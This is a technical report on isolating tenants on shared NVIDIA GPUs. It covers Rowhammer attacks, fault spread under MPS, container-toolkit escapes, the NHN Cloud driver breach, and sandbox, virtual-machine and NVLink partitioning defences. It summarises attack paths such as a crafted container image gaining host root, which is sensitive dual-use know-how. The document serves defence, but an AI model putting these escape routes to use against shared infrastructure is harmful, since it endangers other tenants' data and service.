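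**Replacing vulnerable GDDR6 workstation cards** with data-centre GPUs that use HBM is an operator's strongest technical option. HBM cards have a better record in these tests and often support MIG, which gives each tenant its own memory channels. Hammering affects only nearby rows in the same bank, so MIG should keep it away from other tenants' data, but this is untested because neither GPUBreach nor the other attacks targeted MIG. Replacement is also expensive, and the case for it rests on a lack of successful attacks on HBM cards, which can change quickly. ECC was NVIDIA's main defence against Rowhammer for only 13 months before GPUThor forced it to add others. A permanent fix would need stronger error correction or better defences in the memory chips, and operators cannot add either to existing cards.

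**Keeping untrusted code off shared cards** works whichever memory proves vulnerable next, because every one of these attacks requires the attacker to run its own GPU program. It requires no change to a card that serves only the operator's reviewed models. The danger is greatest from customers' code, notebooks and programs written by models. The code for GPUBreach and GDDRHammer is already public, and The Next Web reported that GPUThor's would follow on 15 November 2026, so an attacker no longer needs to be an expert in memory chips.

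On the five card models known to have Rowhammer bit flips, untrusted code should not run in a container on a server with other tenants, even if it has a GPU to itself. It needs either its own server or a virtual machine with passthrough. With passthrough, the driver that GPUBreach attacks runs inside the tenant's virtual machine, and the IOMMU confines the GPU to that machine's memory. An attacker would gain little from getting root there, because tenants usually already have root in their own virtual machines. None of the five attacks was designed to break through a hypervisor, so this protection is well reasoned but untested.

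## Crashes and slowdowns caused by other tenants

A Rowhammer attacker can crash a GPU by forcing memory errors, but on a GPU shared through MPS, an ordinary programming mistake in one tenant's job can also end every other tenant's job. Even without errors, tenants can slow each other down by needing the same hardware at the same time.

### The path of one bad memory access

Suppose a kernel writes past the end of its array, which programmers call an out-of-bounds access. Liu and colleagues read the driver code that NVIDIA has published to work out what happens next:

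1. The memory management unit finds no physical location for the address. It writes a fault record containing the address, the type of access and the channel that the work came from.
2. The GPU stalls that channel and the others in its time-slice group.
3. The driver's memory module reads the record. Many such faults are harmless, because the data is in host memory and the driver can fetch it. Here, no allocation contains the address, so the driver marks the fault as fatal.
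4. The memory module reports the fault to the resource manager, much of which runs as closed firmware on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor inside the GPU.
5. The resource manager shuts down every channel in the time-slice group.
6. The program gets an error from a later CUDA call and normally exits.

Step 5 determines whose work is lost. Under time-slicing, each process has its own group, so a fault ends only the process that caused it. Under MPS, all the clients' compute channels are in one group, so all the clients fail together. Tenants in different MIG instances have separate groups, and NVIDIA promises that an application failure in one instance does not affect the others.

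The fault record identifies the channel, so the driver could in principle shut down only the client at fault. It shuts down the whole group because the same recovery routine also handles faults in the compute units, and the hardware does not report which channel caused those.

### Which faults spread under MPS

Liu and colleagues sorted GPU faults into 19 scenarios and triggered every one that they could reach from a program.

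| Where the fault arises | Scenarios | Reachable from a program | Spread to all MPS clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory management | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| Compute units | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A program that makes only ordinary CUDA calls can cause ten kinds of fault that end every client's work. The memory faults include out-of-bounds accesses and writes to read-only memory. The compute-unit faults include illegal instructions, misaligned addresses and running out of stack space. Two of the seven memory faults that spread are not among the ten because they require a debugging interface.

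The two memory faults that stay contained come from the copy engine, which moves data between memories. Each client has its own time-slice group for copying, so a copy to a bad address terminates only that client. A kernel that writes to the same address terminates every client.

Liu and colleagues cite a figure that memory-management faults made up 94% of GPU faults in over 2.1 million hours of H100 use. The figure comes from *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), whose preprint counts 1,737 such errors out of 1,821, or 95%. The count excludes errors logged as XID 13, because user jobs usually cause them and they don't harm the GPU. NVIDIA's driver normally logs illegal instructions and similar compute-unit faults under that code. The 94% figure therefore doesn't show that compute-unit faults are rare, and memory faults probably make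 up less than 94% of the crashes that tenants cause each other.

### Containing a fault or recovering from it

To handle memory faults, Liu and colleagues changed about 1,000 lines of the driver's open-source memory module. Their code intercepts a fatal fault before the driver reports it to the resource manager. It first signals the GPU to stop the whole group, then redirects the bad access to a dummy page so that the stalled instruction can finish. MPS removes the faulty client, and the others resume.

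A neighbouring client survived all seven faults that normally spread. In a separate test, a language model's throughput showed no visible drop when its neighbour failed. Removing a faulty client took 0.1 to 0.3 seconds in most tests, and up to 1.04 seconds in tests with as many as eight faulty clients.

In *MPS Error Isolation*, an undated thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, NVIDIA replied that better isolation under MPS would likely reduce performance. The modified driver isolates memory faults without that slowdown, because its extra code runs only after a fatal fault. But the operator would have to maintain the modification through every driver update.

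Compute-unit faults go straight to the closed firmware, so Liu and colleagues settled for fast recovery. Each service has a standby process that is already started, runs outside MPS, and can access the same physical GPU memory. When the shared context fails, the model's weights stay in memory and the standby takes over.

In a test with a 14-billion-parameter language model on an A6000, output stopped for 355 milliseconds, or for 5.5 seconds when the standby had to reload the weights from host memory. A complete restart of the same model on an H100 took 19.5 seconds. Each standby uses about 600 MB of GPU memory, so ten would use about 6 GB. The application must also define what to preserve and where to resume, so the method suits an operator's own services better than customers' code.

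NVIDIA's static partitions, with the partial fault isolation added in driver r610, address the compute-unit faults that Liu and colleagues could only recover from. NVIDIA says the isolation covers "SM-triggered faults" (an SM, or streaming multiprocessor, is a compute unit), but does not specify whether these include a bad memory access that a compute unit starts but the memory management unit reports. Liu and colleagues used an older driver, so they did not test this. An operator should test an out-of-bounds access before relying on r610. NVIDIA promises isolation only between partitions, and several clients can run in the same one, so each tenant needs its own partition.

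| Setup | Who loses work after a bad memory access in a kernel | Who loses work after a compute-unit fault |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | The process at fault | The process at fault |
| MPS | All clients | All clients |
| MPS with static partitions, r610 | Unclear | Clients in the same partition |
| MPS with the modified driver | The client at fault | All clients, briefly if they have standbys |
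| MIG, one process per instance | The process at fault | The process at fault |

### Ten clients on one GPU

If each client causes faults independently, and each fault ends everyone's work, the outage rate that every client sees is the sum of the individual rates:

R = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₁₀

Cui and colleagues found that a server with four H100s had a memory-management error every 307 hours on average, or one per GPU every 1,228 hours. Suppose ten MPS clients share a GPU and each causes faults at that per-GPU rate, about 7.1 times a year. Because a fault in one client brings down all ten, each client would go down about 71 times a year, and other clients would cause about 64 of those outages. Under time-slicing or MIG, each client would go down only from its own faults, about seven times a year.

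The effect of 71 outages a year depends on the workload. A chat service that restarts in 19.5 seconds would be down for about 23 minutes a year, or about 25 seconds with a standby that takes over in 355 milliseconds. A training job that saves its progress every hour would lose an average of half an hour of work per crash, or about 36 hours a year.

Real clients are rarely equally reliable. Suppose instead that nine tested services each cause one fault a year, while a research notebook crashes once every working day, or 250 times a year. All ten clients then go down 259 times a year. If the operator moves the notebook to another GPU, the services go down only nine times a year, so the operator should separate the least reliable client first.

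### Faults that no partition contains

Some faults affect the whole GPU, including every MIG instance on it. One cause is a memory error that ECC can detect but not repair, although the A100 and H100 can often contain it to the processes using the faulty memory. Cui and colleagues estimate from only 24 errors that the H100's recovery features worked 92% of the time, and the H100 logs also contain 19 errors that the GPUs failed to contain.

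Even successful containment may only postpone the interruption, because the GPU doesn't switch to a spare memory row until its next reset, which ends everyone's work. The operator can choose when to reset it, though. In one case on the H100s, draining the server of jobs and resetting the GPU took 19 hours.

A driver hang is harder to plan for. The driver relies on the GSP, and if that stops responding, no tenant can use the GPU normally until the operator resets it or reboots the server. Cui and colleagues counted 3,857 GSP errors on 448 A100s in about two and a half years, and over 99% of them recurred or left the GPU unusable. One recovery took 23 hours. The 608 H100s had three GSP errors in five months, which the researchers attribute partly to better drivers. Staff at the cluster noticed that GSP errors often coincided with heavy machine-learning benchmarks, so a demanding tenant might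 trigger one without doing anything wrong. Driver bugs can also cause GSP errors. NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580 describe a fixed bug in which a failed exchange with the server's firmware led to a GSP timeout.

MIG itself has also had a flaw. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24197*, NVIDIA's Linux driver set up memory routing insecurely by default, which could corrupt data or hang the system when someone changed the partition layout. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24197* rates the flaw as medium severity, 6.5 out of 10, and reports that an attacker needs only local access with low privileges. The score reflects a severe loss of availability but no loss of integrity, although the description mentions data corruption.

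The flaw is fixed in Linux driver versions 535.309.01, 580.159.03 and 595.71.05. It matters most to operators who change partition layouts often, for example by following NVIDIA's suggestion to use seven small instances by day and one large one at night. On an unpatched driver, it is safest to clear every tenant from the GPU before changing any partition, including tenants whose own partitions will stay the same.

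### How one crash ends a job on many GPUs

A large training job divides each step among its GPUs, which must exchange results before the next step. If one GPU stops, the others cannot continue, and the job usually has to restart from its last saved checkpoint. The more servers a job uses, the more often this happens. Cui and colleagues' A100 servers each had a GSP error about every 590 hours, so a job on 16 such servers would have one about every 37 hours, assuming the errors are independent and evenly spread.

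Under MPS, a crash can also spread between tenants who share no GPU. In an example from NVIDIA, client A uses GPU 0, client B uses GPUs 0 and 1, client C uses GPU 1, and client D uses GPU 2. A fatal fault in A ends B's job, and because B also runs on GPU 1, it ends C's job too, while D keeps running.

By the same rule, if one job uses all eight GPUs in a server and shares each GPU with a different small client, a fault in any small client ends all nine jobs. A job that uses several GPUs should therefore not share them with other tenants through MPS.

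### Slowdowns from competition

Most contention doesn't cause a crash. In *AEGIS*, Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Karatay Demiray and colleagues (2025) ran two image-recognition training jobs on a 40 GB A100 under MPS, then added a third and a fourth. All four fitted in memory and finished, but the fourth added little total throughput and substantially increased both the average and the worst slowdown. Free memory alone is therefore a poor guide to how many jobs a GPU can take.

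Out-of-memory failures usually happen early in a job. In the AEGIS study, most occurred during startup or warm-up, and the scheduler retried failed jobs with stricter memory requirements, then on a GPU of their own if necessary. An MPS memory cap makes a client's excessive request fail before it can use up other clients' memory. The cap should include some margin because it also counts memory that CUDA uses internally.

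Jobs can use up a GPU's memory bandwidth while much of its memory is free. If two jobs each need 70% of the bandwidth and get half each, both take 70 ÷ 50 = 1.4 times as long. MIG's separate memory channels prevent this, but MIG itself adds overhead, which Bakita and Anderson measured at 6 to 15% in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*.

Bakita and Anderson also found that under MPS, two clients limited to 50% of the GPU each may get the same half, so they compete while the other half is idle. Earlier work they cite found slowdowns of up to 100 times when two tasks share a compute unit.

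Two resources remain shared even under MIG:

- The PCIe link to the host matters most when tenants load models or keep part of their data in host memory. Two tenants who load large models at the same moment may each wait about twice as long.
- The power limit applies to the whole GPU. When one tenant's heavy arithmetic pushes the chip to its limit, the GPU lowers its clock speed, which can slow a neighbour that uses little power itself.

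An operator can measure contention by timing a job alone and then beside a neighbour that stresses one resource at a time. For continuous monitoring, AEGIS tracks how often the compute units are active, how full they are, and how often the memory is transferring data. Once a new job starts using the GPU, AEGIS collects 30 seconds of readings, and it accepts no further job while the compute units are busy and either of the other two readings is high. Its test workloads finished in 27% less time than when each job had its own GPU, so sharing can be worthwhile if the scheduler stops adding jobs when a GPU is too busy.

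### Telling an accident from an attack

NVIDIA's driver logs GPU errors under numbered XID codes. These help an operator work out how far a fault could spread.

| Code | Meaning | Who may lose work |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | General software error | The process at fault, or all its MPS neighbours |
| 31 | Memory-management error | The process at fault, or all its MPS neighbours |
| 94 | Contained memory error | Processes using the faulty memory |
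| 95 | Uncontained memory error | Everyone on the GPU |
| 119 or 120 | GSP error | Everyone on the GPU |
| 79 | The driver can no longer reach the GPU | Everyone on the GPU |

An error code identifies what failed but not whether anyone intended it. An out-of-bounds access produces code 31 whether the cause is a typo or a customer trying to take down a competitor. The pattern of repeated failures is a better clue. A buggy program tends to fail at the same point until its owner fixes it, while an attacker is more likely to keep submitting short jobs that crash soon after they start running alongside other tenants and never produce useful output.

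MPS makes it harder to find which tenant caused a crash. Its log gives the process ID of a client that causes a fatal memory fault, but for other fatal faults it lists only the clients affected. Standard monitoring tools also show all the clients' activity as the MPS server's. An operator therefore needs a separate record of which tenants were connected at each crash.

Reshuffling the clients among the GPUs after each crash narrows the list of suspects quickly. Suppose 100 clients run on ten GPUs, ten to each, and one of them causes all the crashes. The first crash casts suspicion on the culprit and the nine innocent clients on the same GPU. Each innocent client has a 1 in 11 chance of sharing a GPU with the culprit again after a reshuffle, so on average 0.8 innocent suspects remain after the second crash and 0.07 after the third.

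Some ways of denying service leave no fatal GPU fault in the log. Killing an MPS client while it still has work on the GPU can hang the server or corrupt other clients' results, and the operator then has to restart them all. A malicious client could kill itself this way, and an operator's tools can cause the same problem by accident if they stop jobs with ordinary kill signals. Those tools should first use NVIDIA's command for ending a client safely. A crash in a program's CPU code may have the same effect. *Mps server meet sticky error when one process have segmentation fault*, a user's report on NVIDIA's forum with logs from November 2025, describes such a crash on Thor, an embedded platform.

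An attacker can also prolong an outage. After a fatal fault, the MPS server rejects new clients until all the affected ones have exited, and NVIDIA relies on the clients to exit on their own. A client that ignores the error could keep the GPU out of service, which would cause repeated "server not ready" errors while one old process stays connected. A client might also use up the server's connections, since the server accepts only 60 client contexts per GPU by default. The log would then show failed connection attempts.

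Deliberate overuse of bandwidth or power is the hardest to prove, because it produces no error code and can look the same as a legitimate training job. The operator can move the suspected workload to its own GPU without first establishing intent. This ends the contention on the chip, and a later crash interrupts only that workload unless the fault brings down the server.

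## The driver, the container and the hypervisor as the boundary

Tenants in separate containers on one server share its Linux kernel and NVIDIA driver, even if each tenant has its own GPU. An attacker who exploits a flaw in either can reach the other tenants without defeating the GPU's hardware protections. In November 2026, attackers used NVIDIA driver flaws to break into NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers.

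### One kernel and one driver for every container

A container is a group of ordinary processes that share the host's kernel. The kernel has full control of the machine and limits the files, devices and other processes that those in the container can see. An attacker who takes over the kernel can remove those limits.

Part of NVIDIA's driver runs inside that kernel. When a program in a container makes a CUDA call, NVIDIA's libraries turn the call into a request, and the driver's kernel modules carry it out with the kernel's privileges. A server runs one version of these modules at a time, and they serve all of its GPUs and MIG partitions.

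MIG offers little protection against a compromised driver, because the driver creates the partitions, controls which processes may use them and writes the GPU's page tables. An attacker who controls the driver could change any of these settings and also read every container's host memory.

A typical driver flaw is a failure to check a size or address that a program sends, which may cause the driver to write past the end of a buffer in kernel memory. GPUBreach needed Rowhammer to trigger flaws of this kind, but an attacker doesn't need Rowhammer if an ordinary request can trigger one.

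### How a container gets its GPU

A container cannot use a GPU until software on the host adds it. On NVIDIA systems this is usually the job of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit:

1. A user submits a container image, which packages a program with its files, and asks for a GPU.
2. The container runtime, the host software that starts containers, builds an isolated environment from the image.
3. Before the user's program starts, the runtime runs the toolkit's hooks, which are helper programs for particular points in the startup.
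4. The toolkit makes the GPU's device files visible inside the container and adds the libraries that match the host's driver.
5. The user's program starts, opens the device files and sends requests to the driver.

The toolkit needs administrator rights for step 4 because it changes a container's files and devices from outside the container. It therefore has control of the host while it handles files that a stranger may have supplied. If it wrongly treats one of those files as safe, the stranger can gain the same control.

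### Escapes through the toolkit

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, began by studying GPUs but switched to NVIDIA's container toolkit when they saw how many ways out of a container it might offer. In September 2024 they disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in which the toolkit checked something and used it slightly later. A specially made container image could exploit the delay.

CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) warned that a flaw in the toolkit could let an attacker reach the host's file system and then run code, steal or alter data, or gain higher privileges. The flaw affected versions up to 1.16.1 in their default configuration. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), it did not affect systems that used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way to tell the runtime which devices and files a container needs.

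Wiz withheld the technical details for an extended period so that NVIDIA and cloud providers could fix their systems. The first fix was incomplete, so operators who installed it promptly were still exposed. Trend Micro, another security company, examined the fix in October 2024 and found that a crafted container could still reach the host's files under default settings. The remaining vulnerability is CVE-2025-23359, which The Hacker News (2025) describes as another route to complete host takeover.

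In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described a different flaw, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The toolkit mishandled its hooks, so a privileged process on the host could load a library from a tenant's image. This gave a malicious tenant root access to the host. A three-line build file was enough to create the image.

BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA reports container escape vulnerabilities in Container Toolkit* (2025) lists the fixed versions as Toolkit 1.17.8 and GPU Operator 25.3.1 (NVIDIA's software for managing GPUs under Kubernetes). Administrators who could not update could disable the faulty hook instead. These versions are a minimum, and administrators should still check NVIDIA's later security bulletins.

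These attacks require the attacker to get a malicious image onto the server. A company that runs only images built by its own staff is less exposed, although a supply-chain attack could still compromise one of them. A cloud provider whose customers bring their own images has to assume that some will be malicious.

### The NHN Cloud breach

On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud disclosed a breach affecting its data centre in Gwangju, which houses South Korea's National AI Data Center. Press reports agree on the main facts, but those facts come from the company's own notice and leave large gaps.

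| Question | What NHN has confirmed | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| How did the attackers get in? | They used NVIDIA GPU driver flaws to reach containers | Which flaws, which driver version, and what access the attackers already had |
| How far did they get? | Malware reached at least one hypervisor | How they got there from the containers |
| Were customers affected? | Some customers' virtual servers on a compromised hypervisor exchanged traffic with outside addresses | How many customers, and what the traffic contained |
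| Did data leak? | NHN has not confirmed any leak of personal data | Whether any data left |
| When did it happen? | NHN recorded the first attempt at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November | When the attackers succeeded |

Press reports differ on whether data was stolen or exposed. The headline of *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (Fadilpašić, 2026) has NHN saying that no data was stolen, although the company has only not confirmed a leak, which does not rule one out. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the content of customers' services was exposed. Eastmoney's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026) says only that it was at risk, which fits the other reports better.

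A driver flaw normally helps someone who can already run code on a server to get out of a container, but these attackers reportedly used one to get in. They may have started as customers in a different container or had some other foothold that NHN has not described.

It is also unclear whether the attackers broke through the hypervisor's isolation. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) notes that NHN has not explained how they got from the container to the hypervisor. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), summarising a BleepingComputer report, says that NHN disabled the programming interface of a compromised management tool and revoked privileges that it believed had leaked. Attackers with those privileges might have logged in to the hypervisors, in which case stronger virtual machines would not have stopped them, but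 keeping management credentials away from GPU servers might have.

NVIDIA had disclosed five high-severity driver flaws on 30 September, most of which allowed an attacker to run code and gain privileges. Nobody has publicly linked them to the breach. If the attackers used one, a fix had been available for 60 days before the first recorded attempt.

About 200 institutions and businesses use the Gwangju site, and NHN has more than 7,200 customers. Neither figure shows how many the breach reached. NHN asked customers to search their network logs for two outside addresses, but KBY Technologies points out that a customer who finds neither could still have been breached, since the attackers may have used other addresses.

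An operator can respond to the breach without knowing which flaw was involved. KBY Technologies advises limiting outgoing connections from GPU servers to those the workloads need, which makes it harder for malware to report back or send out data. It also advises customers to ask in writing how their provider isolates tenants from the driver and how quickly the provider installs driver fixes.

The timing and Rowhammer attacks in the earlier sections were researchers' experiments, while the NHN attackers broke into a working cloud. One breach doesn't show which threat is more common, but it supports Wiz's argument that ordinary infrastructure flaws are the more immediate danger for AI systems. Most operators should update the driver and toolkit before adding defences against timing leaks.

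### Stronger boundaries for GPU work

An operator can put more software or hardware between a tenant and the host. The options differ mainly in whether the tenant can still send requests to a driver that other tenants use.

**gVisor**, an open-source sandbox from Google, places a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) itself, so the tenant can reach much less of the host's kernel. It cannot operate the GPU by itself, so it checks each GPU request against a list of permitted types and passes the permitted ones to the host's NVIDIA driver.

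gVisor therefore blocks attacks that need an unusual driver request, but not attacks that exploit a flaw in a request that normal CUDA programs also make. The toolkit may also still run on the host when the container starts, so an operator should not assume that gVisor prevents escapes like the ones Wiz found.

gVisor slows programs that make many system calls, such as those that read large numbers of small files. Calculations on the GPU run at nearly full speed because gVisor is not involved once they start. The less obvious cost is that NVIDIA changes the format of driver requests between versions, and gVisor has to support each version. An urgent driver fix may have to wait for a matching gVisor release.

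Kata Containers runs each container, or small group of containers, inside its own small virtual machine. Users can keep their usual images and Kubernetes tools, but each virtual machine has its own kernel. With passthrough, the NVIDIA driver and, normally, the toolkit also run inside the virtual machine. A tenant who exploits either one gains control only of that virtual machine and must then find a flaw in the hypervisor or the GPU's firmware to get further.

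Each virtual machine takes longer to start than a container and uses extra memory for its own kernel. The GPU reads the virtual machine's memory directly, so the host has to reserve all of it in advance, even if the tenant uses little. Some other small virtual machines start faster because their designers left out most device support, so an operator should check that a product supports GPU passthrough before choosing it.

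**A full virtual machine with passthrough** has essentially the same boundary as Kata, but the tenant manages a complete operating system. This suits customers who want to install their own driver or keep a machine for months. The provider cannot update the driver for them, but an outdated driver mainly endangers the customer's own workloads, while on a container host it would endanger every tenant.

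**A virtual machine with vGPU** needs only a share of a GPU, but its isolation depends on NVIDIA's manager program on the host, which has had flaws. According to GCVE, a public vulnerability database, a 2024 flaw in the vGPU software let unprivileged users carry out privileged operations on the host. VulDB's *CVE-2026-24201 in Virtual GPU Manager* (2026) describes a May 2026 flaw in which the manager could access memory out of bounds, which might let an attacker read or alter data, or cause a crash.

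GPU tenants in containers share a card through a driver on the host. This is largely true of vGPU too, but not of passthrough, so ThreatRoundup's general lesson from the NHN breach, that GPU tenants share a card this way, is too broad. NHN has not said which arrangement its affected customers used, so the breach is not evidence that passthrough failed.

**Bare metal** means giving one tenant an entire physical server with no hypervisor. No other tenant's programs run there, so a kernel or driver flaw exposes nobody else on the server. The tenant can still attack the cluster's network and management systems. The tenant also has more direct access to the server's firmware without a hypervisor, so the operator has to check the firmware before anyone else uses the server.

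The number of GPUs required varies widely. The five small jobs from the earlier example need one GPU under MIG, with or without virtual machines, and five under passthrough. If the jobs belong to five different tenants and each tenant gets a bare-metal server with eight GPUs, they take up 40.

| Boundary | What the tenant can still attack | GPUs for the five jobs | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
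| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, driver and toolkit | 1 | A flaw in any of the three |
| gVisor | gVisor itself, and the driver through permitted requests | 1 | Driver flaws that permitted requests can trigger |
| Virtual machine with MIG-backed vGPU | The hypervisor and NVIDIA's manager program | 1 | Flaws in either, and timing leaks on the GPU |
| Kata or full virtual machine with passthrough | The hypervisor and the GPU's firmware | 5 | Hypervisor flaws, and leaks through the host's memory controller |
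| Bare metal | The server's firmware and the cluster's network | 40 | A breach of the control plane |

For untrusted code that needs a GPU, passthrough is the cheapest option in the table that keeps the tenant away from any NVIDIA software on the host. gVisor is worth adding for medium-trust work that would otherwise run in ordinary containers. Untrusted code that does not need a GPU can run in a small virtual machine on a server without one, where it has no NVIDIA driver to attack.

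### Why driver updates are slow

An operator cannot replace the driver's kernel modules while programs are using them. Updating the driver on a shared server therefore means stopping every GPU job there, and sometimes rebooting. In the earlier cluster with 56 tenants on each server, the operator has to interrupt all 56 or wait for the longest job to finish. The toolkit is easier to update because it runs mainly when a container starts. Running containers can usually continue, and new ones use the fixed version.

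Tenants may also need different drivers. In Red Hat's example, one tenant needs a feature in driver 560 and another needs 550 for compatibility. Red Hat suggests giving each tenant an independent driver through virtual machines or containerized drivers. Containerized drivers are easier to install, but they still load their modules into the host's single kernel, so two tenants on the same server cannot use them to run different versions. That requires virtual machines or separate servers.

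NVIDIA maintains several driver branches, so a tenant who depends on an older branch can often get a security fix without moving to a newer one. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that NVIDIA released fixes for three Linux branches, R535, R580 and R595, in May 2026.

OSG advises updating shared and multi-user systems first, along with those that run untrusted or externally supplied workloads. Suppose an operator has 100 servers, 20 of which run untrusted code, and can take ten out of service at a time. Waiting for running jobs to finish takes up to 24 hours, and updating, rebooting and testing take another hour. Each batch takes up to 25 hours, so the whole cluster takes up to 250 hours, or just over ten days.

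The 20 riskiest servers are safe after 50 hours if the operator starts with them, but some remain exposed for the full ten days if it leaves them until last. Limiting untrusted jobs to four hours would cut each batch of these servers to five hours, so all 20 would be done in ten hours. A short limit on untrusted jobs is therefore useful even when no fix is pending.

A reasonable schedule for a serious driver flaw would be:

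1. **On the day of the notice,** find out which servers run an affected version and stop starting untrusted jobs on them. If attackers are already using the flaw, stop the untrusted jobs that are running as well.
2. **Test the update** on one or two servers with the cluster's most important workloads.
3. **Update the servers that run untrusted code,** then the other servers with several tenants.
4. **Update servers with a single trusted tenant** at a convenient break. A training job that spans many servers should save a checkpoint first, so that the operator can update all of them in one interruption.
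5. **Check the version that each server is actually running.** A server that has installed the new driver but has not yet reloaded it is still vulnerable.

The operator should keep some servers free for this work, since a cluster that is always full has nowhere to move interrupted jobs. In the example, ten servers are a tenth of the cluster, which is a lot of capacity to set aside if driver fixes arrive several times a year. An operator who cannot spare that much can avoid reserving most of it by running untrusted code only on a small group of servers, because most driver flaws then require urgent updates only on that group.

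## Separating tenants on the links between GPUs

A tenant with a GPU to itself may still be able to reach the GPU next to it. NVLink lets a program on one GPU read and write another GPU's memory directly, bypassing the IOMMU. According to Red Hat, GPUs may share an open fabric by default.

PCIe has a similar gap. Two GPUs under the same switch can exchange data through it without the traffic reaching the IOMMU. A PCIe feature called Access Control Services prevents this by sending the traffic up to the CPU, where the IOMMU checks it. Operators of single-tenant clusters often turn the feature off because it slows direct transfers, so operators need to check the setting when they move a server to shared use.

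### NVLink partitions inside one server

In NVIDIA's recent eight-GPU servers, every GPU connects to a set of NVSwitches, chips that route NVLink traffic between any two GPUs. A privileged program called Fabric Manager sorts the GPUs into partitions, and only GPUs in the same partition may exchange data. NVIDIA (2019), in a guide to Fabric Manager that it has kept updating, describes three arrangements for virtual machines:

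- **Full passthrough** gives a tenant's virtual machine the switches as well as the GPUs. For H100 and B200 servers, NVIDIA's device tables list only virtual machines with one GPU or all eight. The hypervisor has to disable the links of a GPU that a tenant gets on its own.
- **Shared NVSwitch** puts the switches under a small trusted virtual machine, the Service VM, and tenants get only GPUs. NVIDIA recommends this arrangement, which allows one, two, four or eight GPUs per tenant. OpenNebula, a cloud platform, uses it.
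- **vGPU** leaves the switches with the host. They start with all traffic between GPUs blocked, and the operator activates a partition before starting each virtual machine.

Under the shared arrangement on an H100 server, the operator picks a partition, has Fabric Manager activate it, and then starts the tenant's virtual machine. Activation programs the switches to block access to GPUs outside the partition. When the tenant leaves, the operator shuts down the virtual machine, deactivates the partition and resets the GPUs.

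Tenants cannot change the switch settings themselves, but on H100 and later servers, GPUs in a tenant's virtual machine send special packets over NVLink to Fabric Manager, the software that configures the switches. They do this partly because one feature needs the settings to change while a job runs. A flaw in how Fabric Manager handles these packets could threaten other partitions. NVIDIA describes no such flaw, but operators should patch Fabric Manager as promptly as the driver, whose version it has to match.

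NVIDIA's nvswitch-audit tool reads the switches' routing tables and counts the links open between each pair of GPUs. NVIDIA recommends running it whenever a partition starts or ends. The tool does not work on B200 and B300 servers, so operators of those servers need another way to confirm that the switches match the planned partitions.

Partitions do little to protect availability. NVIDIA lists some switch errors as always fatal to the whole fabric, and recovering from one requires shutting down every tenant's partition. If the Service VM crashes, tenants keep running, but the operator must restart the VM before starting or ending partitions, and the restart affects the partitions already in use.

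All of this matters mainly for tenants with whole GPUs, since turning on MIG removes a GPU's ability to exchange data over NVLink.

### Three tenants on two link domains

Suppose an H100 server has two active NVLink partitions, one with GPUs 1 to 4 and the other with GPUs 5 to 8. Tenant A needs four GPUs, and tenants B and C need two each. A scheduler that only counts free GPUs might assign them like this:

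- A gets GPUs 1, 2, 3 and 5.
- B gets GPUs 4 and 6.
- C gets GPUs 7 and 8.

B's GPU 4 shares open links with three of A's GPUs, and all three tenants have GPUs in the other partition. An audit of device assignments would miss this because each GPU has only one tenant. The assignment is also slow, because there is no NVLink path between A's GPU 5 and A's other three GPUs, or between B's two GPUs.

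Each partition of four GPUs contains six pairs, so the server has 12 linked pairs. The tenants need eight of them: six for A, one for B and one for C.

| Assignment | Linked pairs that cross tenants | Needed pairs that are linked |
|---|---|---|
| By free GPU, as above | 8 | 4 of 8 |
| A on 1–4, with B and C together on 5–8 | 4 | 8 of 8 |
| A on 1–4, B on 5 and 7, C on 6 and 8, each in its own partition | 0 | 8 of 8 |

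In the second assignment, A moves onto GPUs 1 to 4, but B and C can still reach each other's GPUs. This is easy to miss because the move restores everyone's speed. With three tenants and two partitions, at least two tenants have to share one, so the operator must also split the second partition.

The pairs in the last row come from NVIDIA's default list for the H100, which has no partition with only GPUs 5 and 6. On a B200, the default pairs are 5 with 6 and 7 with 8, so a placement rule copied from one model to the other would fail. Operators can define their own partitions in a configuration file.

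Fabric Manager will not activate a partition if any of its GPUs belong to another active partition. That check would not block the first assignment, because the two large partitions were already active and the scheduler was assigning GPUs inside them. The simplest safeguard is to activate one partition per tenant and have the scheduler assign whole partitions. According to NVIDIA's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers*, GPUs in rack-scale systems report domain and partition identifiers that a scheduler can use as labels.

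### Racks with 72 GPUs

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs, four in each of 18 compute trays, through nine switch trays. By default, the rack starts with a single partition in which all 72 GPUs can share memory (NVIDIA, 2025). The GB300 rack also supports one default partition and multiple user partitions. Untrusted tenants on these racks will share NVLink unless the operator changes the default, although NVIDIA dismissed the GH200 timing leak partly on the grounds that such tenants do not share it. If the operator turns the default partition off, no GPUs can communicate over NVLink until an administrator creates partitions.

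An administrator creates the partitions through the NMX Controller's programming interface or the switches' command line, according to NVIDIA's *NVLink Management Software (NMX + NetQ)*. The controller runs on the switch trays, so a tenant with full control of a compute tray can see which partition it is in but has no command to change it. Each GPU has a partition key, and only GPUs with the same key can communicate. NVIDIA says there is "no communication path" between GPUs in different partitions. Changing partitions disrupts running work, and NVIDIA advises doing it in a maintenance window, so creating a new partition for every short job is impractical.

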